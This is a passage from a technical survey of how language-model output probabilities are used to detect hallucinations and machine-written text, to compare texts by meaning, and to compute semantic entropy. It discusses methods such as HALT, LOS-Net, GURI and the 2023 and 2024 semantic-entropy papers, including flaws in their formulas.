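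The gap between 0.43 and 0.67 probably exaggerates the advantage of reading the sequence. Random guessing scores 0.51 on this test, so the best classifier on summary statistics did worse than chance. That can happen when a detector's threshold is badly set and nearly every response gets the same label, as happened with several of the simple statistics on the reasoning tasks. The gap in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is smaller. On RAGTruth, a set of responses to supplied source material, HALT had an AUROC of 0.71 and the best averaged statistic had 0.66. On a second set, FAVA, the figures were 0.61 and 0.54. On code, the average alternatives entropy had a higher F1 than HALT, 0.67 compared with 0.48.

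It is also unclear how much token order matters. A network that runs in both directions beat one that runs only forward, 0.67 to 0.60, but a sequence model also receives individual values that averaging loses, such as the probability of a single very unlikely token. Shuffling the positions before training would separate these two explanations. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that the shape of the distribution of token entropies carries information beyond their mean, which suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on order.

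Order seems to matter more in long chains of reasoning. *ERR+* (2026) found that in mathematical problems, the running average of token entropy fell steadily after an early exploratory phase when the final answer was correct, and stayed high when it was wrong. The decline shows only that the model has settled on a solution, so a model that settles early on a wrong one could produce it too.

Two checks make it more likely that HALT detects something about errors. Response length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so HALT isn't just detecting long answers. Shapiro and colleagues trained a text classifier on the same responses, and it reached an F1 of only 0.62. The log-probabilities therefore held information that this classifier did not extract from the words.

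However, these results come from teacher forcing, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring responses from many different sources. When Llama wrote the answers itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, but only 0.65 on questions in a conversation and 0.59 on news summaries. HALT also transfers poorly between models. The F1 score of the detector trained on Llama's log-probabilities fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to random guessing, when it was applied to those of Qwen 2.5 7B, so each model needs its own detector.

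### What the alternatives add

LOS-Net, an earlier detector, also uses the probabilities of the alternative tokens at each position. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) explains why these matter with two distributions that both give the chosen token a probability of 0.5. One other token has the remaining 0.5 in the first distribution, while 50 other tokens have 0.01 each in the second. The surprisal is 0.69 in both cases, but the token entropy is 0.69 in the first and 2.65 in the second.

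LOS-Net sorts the probabilities at each position from highest to lowest and keeps the top 1,000. It adds the chosen token's probability and its rank in the full vocabulary, and a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) processes the whole sequence. To measure how much the other tokens' probabilities contribute, Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained networks on only the chosen token's probability and rank. The table shows AUROC for detecting errors by two models on three tasks: answering HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts; judging whether film reviews are positive; and answering questions about film roles.

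| Model and task | Best simple score | Chosen token only, learned | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, reviews | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B, film roles | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, reviews | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B, film roles | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The alternatives helped in every case, by about 0.02 to 0.06. On film reviews, most of the improvement came from training a network at all. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied a detector trained on one language model directly to another, it didn't beat the simple scores, but after a minute of further training on the new model it usually did.

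Neither LOS-Net nor HALT is better everywhere. Shapiro and colleagues rebuilt LOS-Net with 20 candidates and trained it on HALT's data, where it reached an F1 of 0.61, compared with HALT's 0.67. But LOS-Net did better when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. On film roles, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for HALT, which had no training on that dataset.

Both detectors discard the identity of the tokens. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* that a model may split its probability between "big" and "small" or between "big" and "huge". Replacing "big" with "small" changes the claim, while replacing it with "huge" barely does, but a detector that uses only probabilities cannot distinguish the two cases. Their detector, GURI, gives every token a fixed random list of numbers as an identifier and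 combines it with the token's probability. Across three open models and three sets of questions, GURI had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for LOS-Net. On GPT-4.1 it raised the average from 0.67 to 0.72, with no improvement on one of the three sets.

The results don't show that GURI recognizes conflicts of meaning. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, random identifiers worked better than embeddings, even though embeddings contain information that "big" and "huge" are similar and random identifiers don't. GURI also reduces each candidate's identifier and probability to a single number before its main network compares the candidates, which leaves little information for comparing their meanings. GURI may instead learn which tokens tend to accompany errors in a dataset. For example, if a model is often wrong about dates, years among the candidates would be a useful warning.

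Tests on new data partly support this reading. GURI kept some of its advantage when Goldshtein and colleagues transferred it between two sets of trivia-style questions, but its average AUROC fell to 0.53 when they transferred it to or from a dataset that supplies a passage with each question. The labels are also rough, because an answer counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in 100 tokens of output, including text the model produced after its answer ended.

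### Other causes of a low probability

A token can be improbable for many reasons besides a joke or an error. It may be a rare word, part of an unusual style or a grammatical mistake, or it may be correct but report something unlikely. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates this with sentences about moons. People on Earth talk about one moon far more often than about several, so "The moons emerge" is an unlikely message in correct grammar, while "The moon emerge" is a likely message with a grammatical mistake. The ungrammatical sentence could be more or less probable than the grammatical one, depending on whether the message about several moons is rarer than the mistake.

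Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this mixing directly in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They scored Dutch sentences by their average log-probability under Gemma 2 9B. When two sentences differed only in a small grammatical change, the grammatical one scored higher in 86% of cases. When they compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from across the whole dataset, the AUROC was only 0.63. Both comparisons used the same sentences and scores, but the sentences in a pair share a topic and most of their words.

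The model's internal activations separated grammar from the other influences better than its output probabilities did. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations, using English sentences and copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or reordering words. On the same Dutch data, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73. It did worse than log-probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests it had learned something fairly specific to grammar. A model can therefore contain information about a property that its output probabilities mix with other influences.

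One way to reduce the effect of rare words is to compare a token's probability with and without its context. Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, define this contrast as

$$\delta_t = \log \frac{p(x_t \mid \text{context})}{p(x_t \mid \text{start of text})}$$

Suppose that "photosynthesis" and "the" each have a probability of 0.02 at some point in a biology article, so both have a surprisal of 3.91. At the start of a text, their probabilities are 0.000002 and 0.05. The contrast is 9.21 for "photosynthesis" and −0.92 for "the", which shows that the context made the rare word much more likely and the common one less likely.

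This is close to the correction that Holtzman and colleagues applied to multiple-choice answers. It has a similar weakness, because a token's chance of opening a text differs from how common the token is overall. Word endings and many verbs almost never come first, so their contrast can be high even where they are unremarkable.

Sun and Cai also adjust for how predictable a position is. They subtract the expected log-probability from the actual one and divide by the standard deviation σ. Since the expected log-probability is the negative of the token entropy *H*, the result is

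$$z_t = \frac{H_t - \text{surprisal}_t}{\sigma_t}$$

In the toy example, "Paris" has a value of 0.5 and "London" has −2.9, so "London" is far less likely than a typical draw from that distribution. A surprisal of 2.30 would be unremarkable at a position where ten tokens were about equally likely.

Sun and Cai used these features to detect machine-written text and text from a model's training data. To test detection of machine-written text, they paired 600 human passages with GPT-4o continuations of the same openings, cut to the same length. Their method separated the two with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.996, even though the probabilities came from models other than GPT-4o. This result doesn't show what the passages mean or whether they are true.

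A model's output probabilities also reflect whether a text was in its training data. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LOS-Net to recognize excerpts from books in a model's training data, its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 for detecting errors on HotpotQA. Publication dates may explain part of this result, because many of the excerpts from outside the training data came from books released after 2023. Still, a falsehood that a model has memorized can have much lower surprisal than an accurate account of a recent event.

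Combining responses from several sources can cause a serious problem in hallucination datasets. If the false answers come mostly from one writer or model and the correct ones from another, a network can score well by recognizing the source. HALT's main test used responses of mixed origin, and the length check doesn't rule this out. A better test would take true and false answers from the same model, on the same topics and in the same style.

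A detector can also use evidence other than a language model's probabilities. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) computes 33 features for each token, only six of which come from a language model's predictions. Most of the others describe the text, including whether its words appear in the source document. Seven come from a separate model that judges whether one passage supports or contradicts another. An unusual name that appears in the source would have high surprisal, but its overlap with the source would be evidence that it isn't hallucinated.

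## Comparing two texts by what the model expects next

Comparing what a model would write after each of two texts avoids some of the problems of interpreting the probabilities of the texts themselves. In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) propose that a text's meaning, for a given model, is the probability distribution the model assigns to the text's possible continuations. If two texts have the same distribution, what the model writes next gives no evidence of which text it was given. The proposal builds on the distributional hypothesis in linguistics that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

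### Sampling and scoring continuations

To compare two texts *u* and *v*, Liu and colleagues sample 20 continuations of each, with at most 20 tokens per continuation, and put all 40 into a pool *C*. They then compute the length-normalized probability of every continuation twice, once after *u* and once after *v*. The distance between the texts is the average gap between the logarithms of the two scores:

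$$d(u,v) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} \left| \log P_{\text{norm}}(t \mid u) - \log P_{\text{norm}}(t \mid v) \right|$$

Both scores apply to the same continuation, so its length is the same in both, and a rare word in it lowers both and largely cancels out. Here is a toy pool of three continuations, with invented scores:

| Continuation | After "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking." | After "A dog is barking." | Difference in logs |
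|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't sleep." | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "Cody wants his dinner." | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| "The dog's name is Spot." | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 |

The gaps are 0, 2.08 and 0.69, so the distance is 0.92. A paraphrase such as "There's a dog barking." would probably have nearly the same scores as "A dog is barking.", so the distance between them would be close to 0.

Liu and colleagues compared their distances with human ratings of sentence similarity on seven datasets. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 100 means the method and the raters ranked all the pairs in the same order.

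| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Single next-token distribution, Falcon 7B | 22.4 |
| Probability of one sentence after the other, Falcon 7B | 47.5 |
| ST5 embeddings (11B), no training on sentence comparison | 58.0 |
| Continuations, GPT-2 | 49.3 |
| Continuations, Falcon 7B | 65.7 |
| Continuations, LLaMA 33B | 66.6 |
| SimCSE embeddings, trained to compare sentences | 76.3 |

Comparing two texts by a single next-token distribution works badly because words such as "The" are likely after many sentences, whatever the sentences are about. Comparing them by longer continuations worked better than using embeddings from models not trained to compare sentences, but worse than SimCSE.

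Small changes to the form of the input had large effects. When the researchers stopped adding a full stop to sentences that lacked one, the correlation for Falcon 7B fell from 65.7 to 60.1. A full stop affects what is likely to come next, even though it hardly changes what the sentence means. Adding "This sentence implies" to each text raised the correlation for LLaMA 13B from 65.3 to 77.8, probably because the continuations then stayed closer to the sentence's content. A distribution over continuations therefore reflects both meaning and other things that influence what people write next.

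The method also takes a lot of computation, because every new pair of texts needs its own continuations. Reusing a fixed set of 20 continuations would make it practical for searching large collections, but on one dataset this cut the correlation from 74.7 to 49.4. It also relies on teacher forcing, which in practice usually requires an open model.

### Finding which text implies the other

"Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" implies "A dog is barking", but not the reverse. A symmetric similarity score, such as the usual comparison of two embeddings, is the same in either order, so it can't show which sentence implies the other.

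Liu and colleagues work out which sentence implies the other by taking the lower of the two scores for each continuation, which represents what the sentences have in common. In the toy case, these lower scores are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10. Their distance is 2.08 / 3, or 0.69, from the Cody sentence's scores and 0.69 / 3, or 0.23, from the general sentence's scores. The test treats the closer sentence as the implied one, so it correctly concludes that the Cody sentence implies the general one.

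Anything that follows from "A dog is barking" also follows from the Cody sentence, so if continuations mostly state consequences, those that suit the general sentence should also suit the specific one. But some continuations, such as "The dog's name is Spot", suit only the general sentence, because it leaves open possibilities that the specific one rules out. These continuations work against the expected result. Liu and colleagues accept that they exist but expect continuations that state consequences to outweigh them.

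With LLaMA 13B, the test found the right direction in 63.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset of human-labeled entailments, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this success may come from sentence length rather than implication. The difference between the two distances equals the average of the last column in the toy table, so the result depends only on which sentence makes the pooled continuations more probable on average. A longer sentence may do that just by giving the model more context, and in SNLI the implying sentence is usually longer. Liu and colleagues compared their test with guessing and two likelihood scores, but not with a rule that always picks the longer sentence.

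*Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (2024) defines a broader distance between two items, based on the descriptions that fit them. Under certain assumptions, Liu and colleagues' distance is the special case in which the descriptions are continuations. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares models instead of texts by scoring a fixed set of responses under each model.

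### How much of a text its output probabilities preserve

Output probabilities can preserve much of the text that came before them. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a single next-token distribution to reconstruct each hidden prompt, and recovered 27% of the prompts word for word from Llama 2 7B and 23% from its chat version. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used distributions from several steps and recovered 51% from the chat version. Their best result on Llama 3 Instruct was 33%, and on a separate collection of conversational prompts to Llama 2 Chat it was 13%. A company whose interface exposes probabilities therefore can't assume its hidden instructions will stay secret.

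Word-for-word recovery shows that the probabilities preserve wording as well as meaning. Otherwise, nobody could tell from them whether a prompt said "quit" or "resigned". Morris and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts. The replacement barely changed the overall next-token distribution farther along in the text, but the probabilities of unlikely tokens still reflected which word had been used.

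How much these traces matter depends on how the texts are compared. Liu and colleagues sample continuations from the model, so very unlikely tokens rarely appear among them. Those tokens can matter much more in Kainan and Zychlinski's boilerplate detector, which uses the whole vocabulary.

### What equal probabilities guarantee

Identifiability theory studies which features of a model's internal representations are fixed by its output probabilities. In a typical model, the text so far becomes one vector and each token has another, and a token's logit is the dot product of the two. Researchers often find that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, prove that this corresponds to a symmetry in the probabilities. Counting only the parts of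 the vectors that affect the output, the differences are parallel exactly when there is a nonzero constant β such that, for every context *s*,

$$\log \frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta \log \frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}$$

If β is 1 and "easy" is four times as likely as "easiest" in some context, then "lucky" is four times as likely as "luckiest" in the same context. The theorem does not require the tokens to mean anything, and Marconato and colleagues note that random strings such as "1fv0sywi" could show the same pattern. With real words, the pattern probably reflects regularities in human writing.

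They also prove that some linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token distributions or in none of them. For example, a linear formula applied to a text's vector might reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if then asked whether the text was in English. Under the theorem's conditions, a similar formula would work for every other model with the same distributions, so the property doesn't depend on the details of one network.

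This guarantee requires exact equality, which separately trained models are unlikely to reach. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, even when no linear transformation comes close to matching their internal representations. Two models that usually give similar probabilities may therefore still represent a text quite differently. The paper also defines a stricter distance for which closeness guarantees similar representations.

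A next-token distribution also assigns probabilities to an unordered list of tokens, with no information about how their meanings relate, as Wang points out in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026). Training a model to predict tokens can supply some of this information. Wang proves that if a model predicts accurately, reasonably common tokens that occur in similar contexts have vectors that are close together. But opposites such as "big" and "small" also occur in similar contexts, so tokens with close vectors don't necessarily have similar meanings.

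### The dispute over form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language modeling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things speakers want to convey and lie outside language. A model trained only on text has access only to the form of the expressions. On this view, a model that continues "A dog is barking" and "There's a dog barking" in the same way has learned that the two strings are used alike, but it has not learned to connect either of them to dogs.

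On the distributional view, people write text for a purpose, so their choices are evidence of what sentences mean. After "I have two cats", a writer is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which is redundant. "One is orange" is a more natural continuation.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this reply into a proof. In the simplest version, writers choose at random from all the sentences they believe to be true. Sentence *x* then entails sentence *y* exactly when

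$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

A writer who has just written *x* believes it and could write it again. Another sentence, *y*, is as likely to come next as a repeat of *x* only if *y* is true in every situation in which *x* is true. For example, after "John has at least two cats", the writer is as likely to write "John has at least one cat" as to repeat the first sentence. After "John has at least one cat", the writer is less likely to write "John has at least two cats" than to repeat the first sentence, because John may have only one cat. The paper derives a more complex equation for writers who try to be informative and brief. Both results assume a model that has learned the probabilities of text perfectly.

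Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the second equation on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. On four general datasets, the resulting score detected entailment better than chance, and models that predicted text more accurately generally did better. But the relationship between the score and entailment was the reverse of what the theory predicts. Writers who avoid redundancy should seldom state something that already follows from what they have written, yet the models gave such sentences higher probabilities than this would imply.

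The reversal probably occurs because people repeat themselves and summarize. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, at least about one sentence in 1,000 followed logically from the five before it, whereas the theory would allow about one in 100,000. The original direction still worked better on sentences that tested "and" and "or", so anyone who uses such a score needs labeled examples to find out which direction applies.

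These results are good evidence that text prediction teaches models something about how sentences relate in meaning. They don't refute Bender and Koller, whose definition of meaning requires a link to something outside the text, because entailment is a relation between sentences. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen claim only that an ideal model captures meaning in the sense of entailment, so the two sides partly disagree about what to call meaning. Bender and Koller's objection concerns training on text alone, whereas many current models also learn from images or from rewards for correct answers, which give them information beyond the form of language.

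Some tasks depend mainly on how sentences relate to each other, such as finding paraphrases, detecting contradictions between documents and grouping sampled answers by meaning (often done with a separate entailment model). A language model could be good at all of these even if Bender and Koller are right that meaning can't be learned from text alone. Fact-checking, however, depends on how sentences relate to the world. Similar continuations may show that two articles make the same claim, but they don't show that the claim is true.

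Even when only relations matter, someone has to decide which differences count. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) requires the user to specify in advance which phrases share a meaning. Its example is a model that could recommend "urgent review", "immediate escalation" or "routine follow-up". Suppose their probabilities are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. Urgent action leads with 0.60 if the first two count as the same recommendation, but routine follow-up leads with 0.40 if a hospital treats them as different levels of urgency.

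## Computing semantic entropy step by step

To compute semantic entropy, a program samples several answers to a question, uses an entailment test to group those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy of the totals. A high value suggests that the model would give a different answer if asked again. Kuhn and two colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and tested it on short answers. In 2024 the three of them and Jannik Kossen published a revised version in *Nature* that changed the formula and extended the method to longer text.

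### Sampling answers and grouping them

The procedure starts with a question *x* and a number of samples *M*, usually ten:

1. Sample *M* answers from one model, changing only the random seed. Record the probability of each answer if the interface reports it.
2. Put the first answer in a meaning cluster of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster. If each of the two entails the other, add the new answer to that cluster.
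4. If the new answer matches no cluster, start a new one.

A separate model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a fairly small model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They put the question in front of each answer, because a short reply such as "Paris" can be read as a claim only in context. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5, which they prompted with the question and both answers to choose one of the same three labels.

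The test has to run in both directions because a precise answer entails a vague one but not the reverse. In one of the 2024 examples, LLaMA 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the answers fell into two clusters and the model appeared uncertain, even though the difference wouldn't matter to most people who ask the question.

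Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and only nine if they all mean the same thing. This saving relies on the rule that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. A model's judgments don't always follow this rule, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 judgments by hand on each of two question sets and found that about 93% were right on one and about 95% on the other. Researchers have since proposed other ways to group answers, some of which avoid sharp boundaries between clusters.

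### Turning clusters into an entropy

The probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the strings that express it. With *c* for a cluster and *s* for an answer,

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

In the Paris example, merging "Paris" (0.5) and "It's Paris" (0.4) gives one cluster with a probability of 0.9 and leaves "London" with 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.94 over strings to 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33 over meanings. If the second answer were "Rome", no answers would merge, and the semantic entropy would also be 0.94.

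The difference between the two entropies has an exact interpretation. By the chain rule for entropy,

$$H(\text{strings}) = SE(x) + \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, H(\text{strings within } c)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about wording once the meaning is fixed. In the example, the Paris cluster splits its probability 5 to 4 between two phrasings, which has an entropy of 0.69. Multiplying this by the cluster's probability of 0.9 gives 0.62, which is the whole gap between 0.94 and 0.33, apart from rounding. Since the last term is never negative, grouping answers can only lower the entropy or leave it the same.

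In practice, nobody can list every string a model might write, so the program works with the clusters *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>K</sub> that turn up in the samples. Farquhar and colleagues rescale their probabilities to sum to 1 before taking the entropy:

$$\hat{P}(C_i \mid x) = \frac{P(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(C_j \mid x)} \qquad SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \hat{P}(C_i \mid x) \log \hat{P}(C_i \mid x)$$

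The rescaling is necessary because the method also applies length normalization, which makes the scores in the Paris example sum to 1.23. Dividing by that total gives 0.92 for Paris and 0.08 for London, with a semantic entropy of 0.28 instead of 0.33. However, rescaling discards information about how much probability the samples missed, so clusters with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 get the same entropy as clusters with 0.9 and 0.1.

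If the interface doesn't report probabilities, the share of samples in each cluster can replace them. This version is discrete semantic entropy. With *n*<sub>i</sub> for the number of samples in cluster *i*,

$$\hat{P}(C_i \mid x) = \frac{n_i}{M}$$

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the target of a drug, and it names one protein six times, another three times and a third once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is

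$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

This value is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The minimum is 0, when all ten answers agree, and the maximum is 2.30, when all ten differ. The blog post *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy* (2024), which rebuilds the method in code, notes that a worked example in the supplement to the *Nature* paper uses base-10 logarithms. In base 10, the same ten answers score 0.39. The base doesn't affect how questions rank, but a threshold chosen for one base is wrong for another.

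### Two formulas for the same quantity

The 2023 and 2024 papers define semantic entropy in the same way but estimate it differently. The formula that Kuhn and colleagues printed in 2023 gives every cluster equal weight:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log P(C_i \mid x)$$

On the Paris example, this gives (0.105 + 2.303) / 2, or 1.20, compared with 0.33 for the 2024 formula. No distribution over two meanings can have an entropy above 0.69, so 1.20 isn't a valid value. The two formulas can also move in opposite directions:

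| Probabilities of two clusters | 2023 formula | 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.06 |

As the probability of one answer approaches 1, the correct entropy falls, but the 2023 formula's score rises because it gives half the weight to the second answer, whose surprisal becomes very large. For any number of clusters whose probabilities sum to 1, the 2023 formula gives its lowest score when all the clusters are equally likely, which is when the model is most uncertain.

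The 2023 score still predicted errors fairly well, probably for two reasons. First, its minimum rises with the number of clusters, which is itself a useful signal. With the largest model in the 2023 tests, the number of clusters had an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia questions, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. Second, real cluster probabilities usually sum to less than 1 because the samples miss some answers. Low values can then show that the model has spread its probability widely, and the 2024 formula removes this information.

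Kuhn and colleagues describe their formula as an unbiased estimator, or one that is right on average. This would be true if the formula averaged over samples instead of clusters. If nine of ten samples are Paris and one is London, averaging the surprisal of each sample's cluster gives (9 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 10, or 0.33, which is the correct value. In a blog post about the 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues write that the old and new estimators should have the same expected value but the new one gave much better results. They also disclose that bugs in handling tokens had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

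Software can differ from both papers. By default, *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, from LM-Polygraph, a public library of uncertainty measures, averages over samples, but it computes a cluster's probability by adding the probability of every sample in it, including repeats. Suppose the ten samples are "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once. The Paris cluster's probability is then 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4, or 4.1, and the final score is −1.04, although an entropy can't be negative. An option to count each string only once fixes this, but it is off by default.

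Repeats also affect the 2024 formula. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) writes the formula's cluster probabilities as a sum over responses, which a programmer could easily read as a sum over all samples. For the ten samples above, that would give the Paris cluster 98% of the total and lower the semantic entropy from 0.33 to 0.11. Likely answers would count twice, once because they come up often and again because each copy has a high probability. The effect is largest for answers of a word or two, since a model seldom writes the same long sentence twice. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking the formula, the logarithm and the treatment of repeats.

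### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The two papers tested semantic entropy in quite different conditions:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters | LLaMA 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion) |
| Questions | TriviaQA (trivia) and CoQA (questions about a given passage), about 8,000 each | TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school arithmetic), 400 each |
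| Form of the answers | Mostly words or short phrases | One sentence |
| Sampling | 10 answers at temperature 0.5 | 10 answers at temperature 1, leaving out unlikely tokens |
| Entailment judge | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 |
| Test of correctness | Overlap in words with a reference answer | GPT-4 compares the meaning with a reference answer |

In both papers, the researchers generated an answer separately from the ten samples, using settings that favor likely text, and marked that answer as right or wrong. Semantic entropy is thus a score for the question, and it predicts whether the model's best attempt will be wrong.

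In 2023, the largest OPT model gave an average of 3.9 distinct answers to the trivia questions it got wrong and 1.9 to those it got right. Semantic entropy predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-normalized entropy over strings scored slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.75.

If the sampling temperature is too low, the samples are nearly identical and can't be used to measure uncertainty, but if it is too high, they stop making sense. At a temperature of 1.5, many of the OPT answers on CoQA were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the entailment judge was right in only 61% of cases. String entropy did better than semantic entropy at such high temperatures.

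The advantage over string entropy was larger in 2024. Farquhar and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the 30 combinations of six models and five sets of questions:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Length-normalized entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.687 |

The form of the answers probably explains part of the larger gap. A full sentence can be phrased in many more ways than a one-word answer, so there is more uncertainty about wording to remove. The new formula, the repaired code and the better entailment judge may also have contributed. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, and the discrete version did about as well.

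P(True) is the main alternative to semantic entropy. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues proposed it at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The researcher samples several answers, lists them in a new prompt as brainstormed ideas, and asks the model whether one of them is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability of the token for "true", so P(True) is a label-word detector for correctness.

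Kadavath and colleagues found that listing several samples improved the judgments, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. Adding worked examples with known answers to the prompt improved the judgments' calibration more than their AUROC. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The classifier in the 2024 comparison is a simpler version of this idea, a logistic regression on the model's final internal activations.

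The comparison was uneven in some respects. P(True) had up to 20 worked examples in its prompt and the classifier had 400 training questions, while semantic entropy needed no labeled answers. But semantic entropy used GPT-3.5, which was probably better than the smaller models at judging whether two sentences had the same meaning. P(True) also seemed to improve with model size, so its average over mostly small models may understate its performance on larger ones.

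*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer models with nearly the same sets of questions. P(True) had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy on three of the four models, including Llama 3.1 8B (0.69 against 0.63). Semantic entropy was ahead only on Llama 3.1 70B (0.78 against 0.75). Its 2024 advantage over P(True) therefore doesn't hold for every model, and it doesn't depend on model size in the way the 2024 results suggested.

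### Which errors the method can catch

Semantic entropy can detect confabulations because these errors are arbitrary and change when the model answers again with a different random seed. In one of the 2024 examples, LLaMA 2 70B described the function of the protein STARD10 in three samples, connecting it once to the cell's skeleton, once to cell division and once to the breakdown of fats. Only the last is close to the reference answer, that the protein carries lipids. Each description forms its own cluster, so the entropy is high, which correctly indicates that the model has no stable answer.

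A consistent error has the opposite effect. All ten samples fall into one cluster, so the entropy is 0, the same as for a fact the model has learned perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues list three kinds of failure that their method won't catch:

- The model has learned false facts or a faulty way of reasoning.
- Its training doesn't carry over to a new setting.
- It deceives the user deliberately.

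They describe what remains as careless errors, and they recommend semantic entropy for ruling those out, not for guaranteeing that an answer is true.

The AUROC of 0.790 measures how well the method detects all wrong answers, including consistent errors as well as confabulations. The method probably scores higher on confabulations alone, but measuring that would require labels that show which errors were arbitrary.

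Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations make up a large share of the errors, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle learn to recognize any kind of error. This is weak evidence, because a simple classifier trained on 400 questions may be a poor detector. A more direct test would count how many wrong answers change when the model is sampled again. The share of confabulations will also differ between models, and recent ones may make a larger share of consistent errors.

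### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A biography or medical summary contains many claims, and some may be true while others are false. Two sampled biographies almost never entail each other, so clustering whole texts would put nearly every sample in its own cluster. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't work either, because the next sentence might be about the person's family in one sample and their career in another. That difference shows uncertainty about the order of the facts, not about the facts themselves.

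Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions with short answers:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the text that came before the claim.
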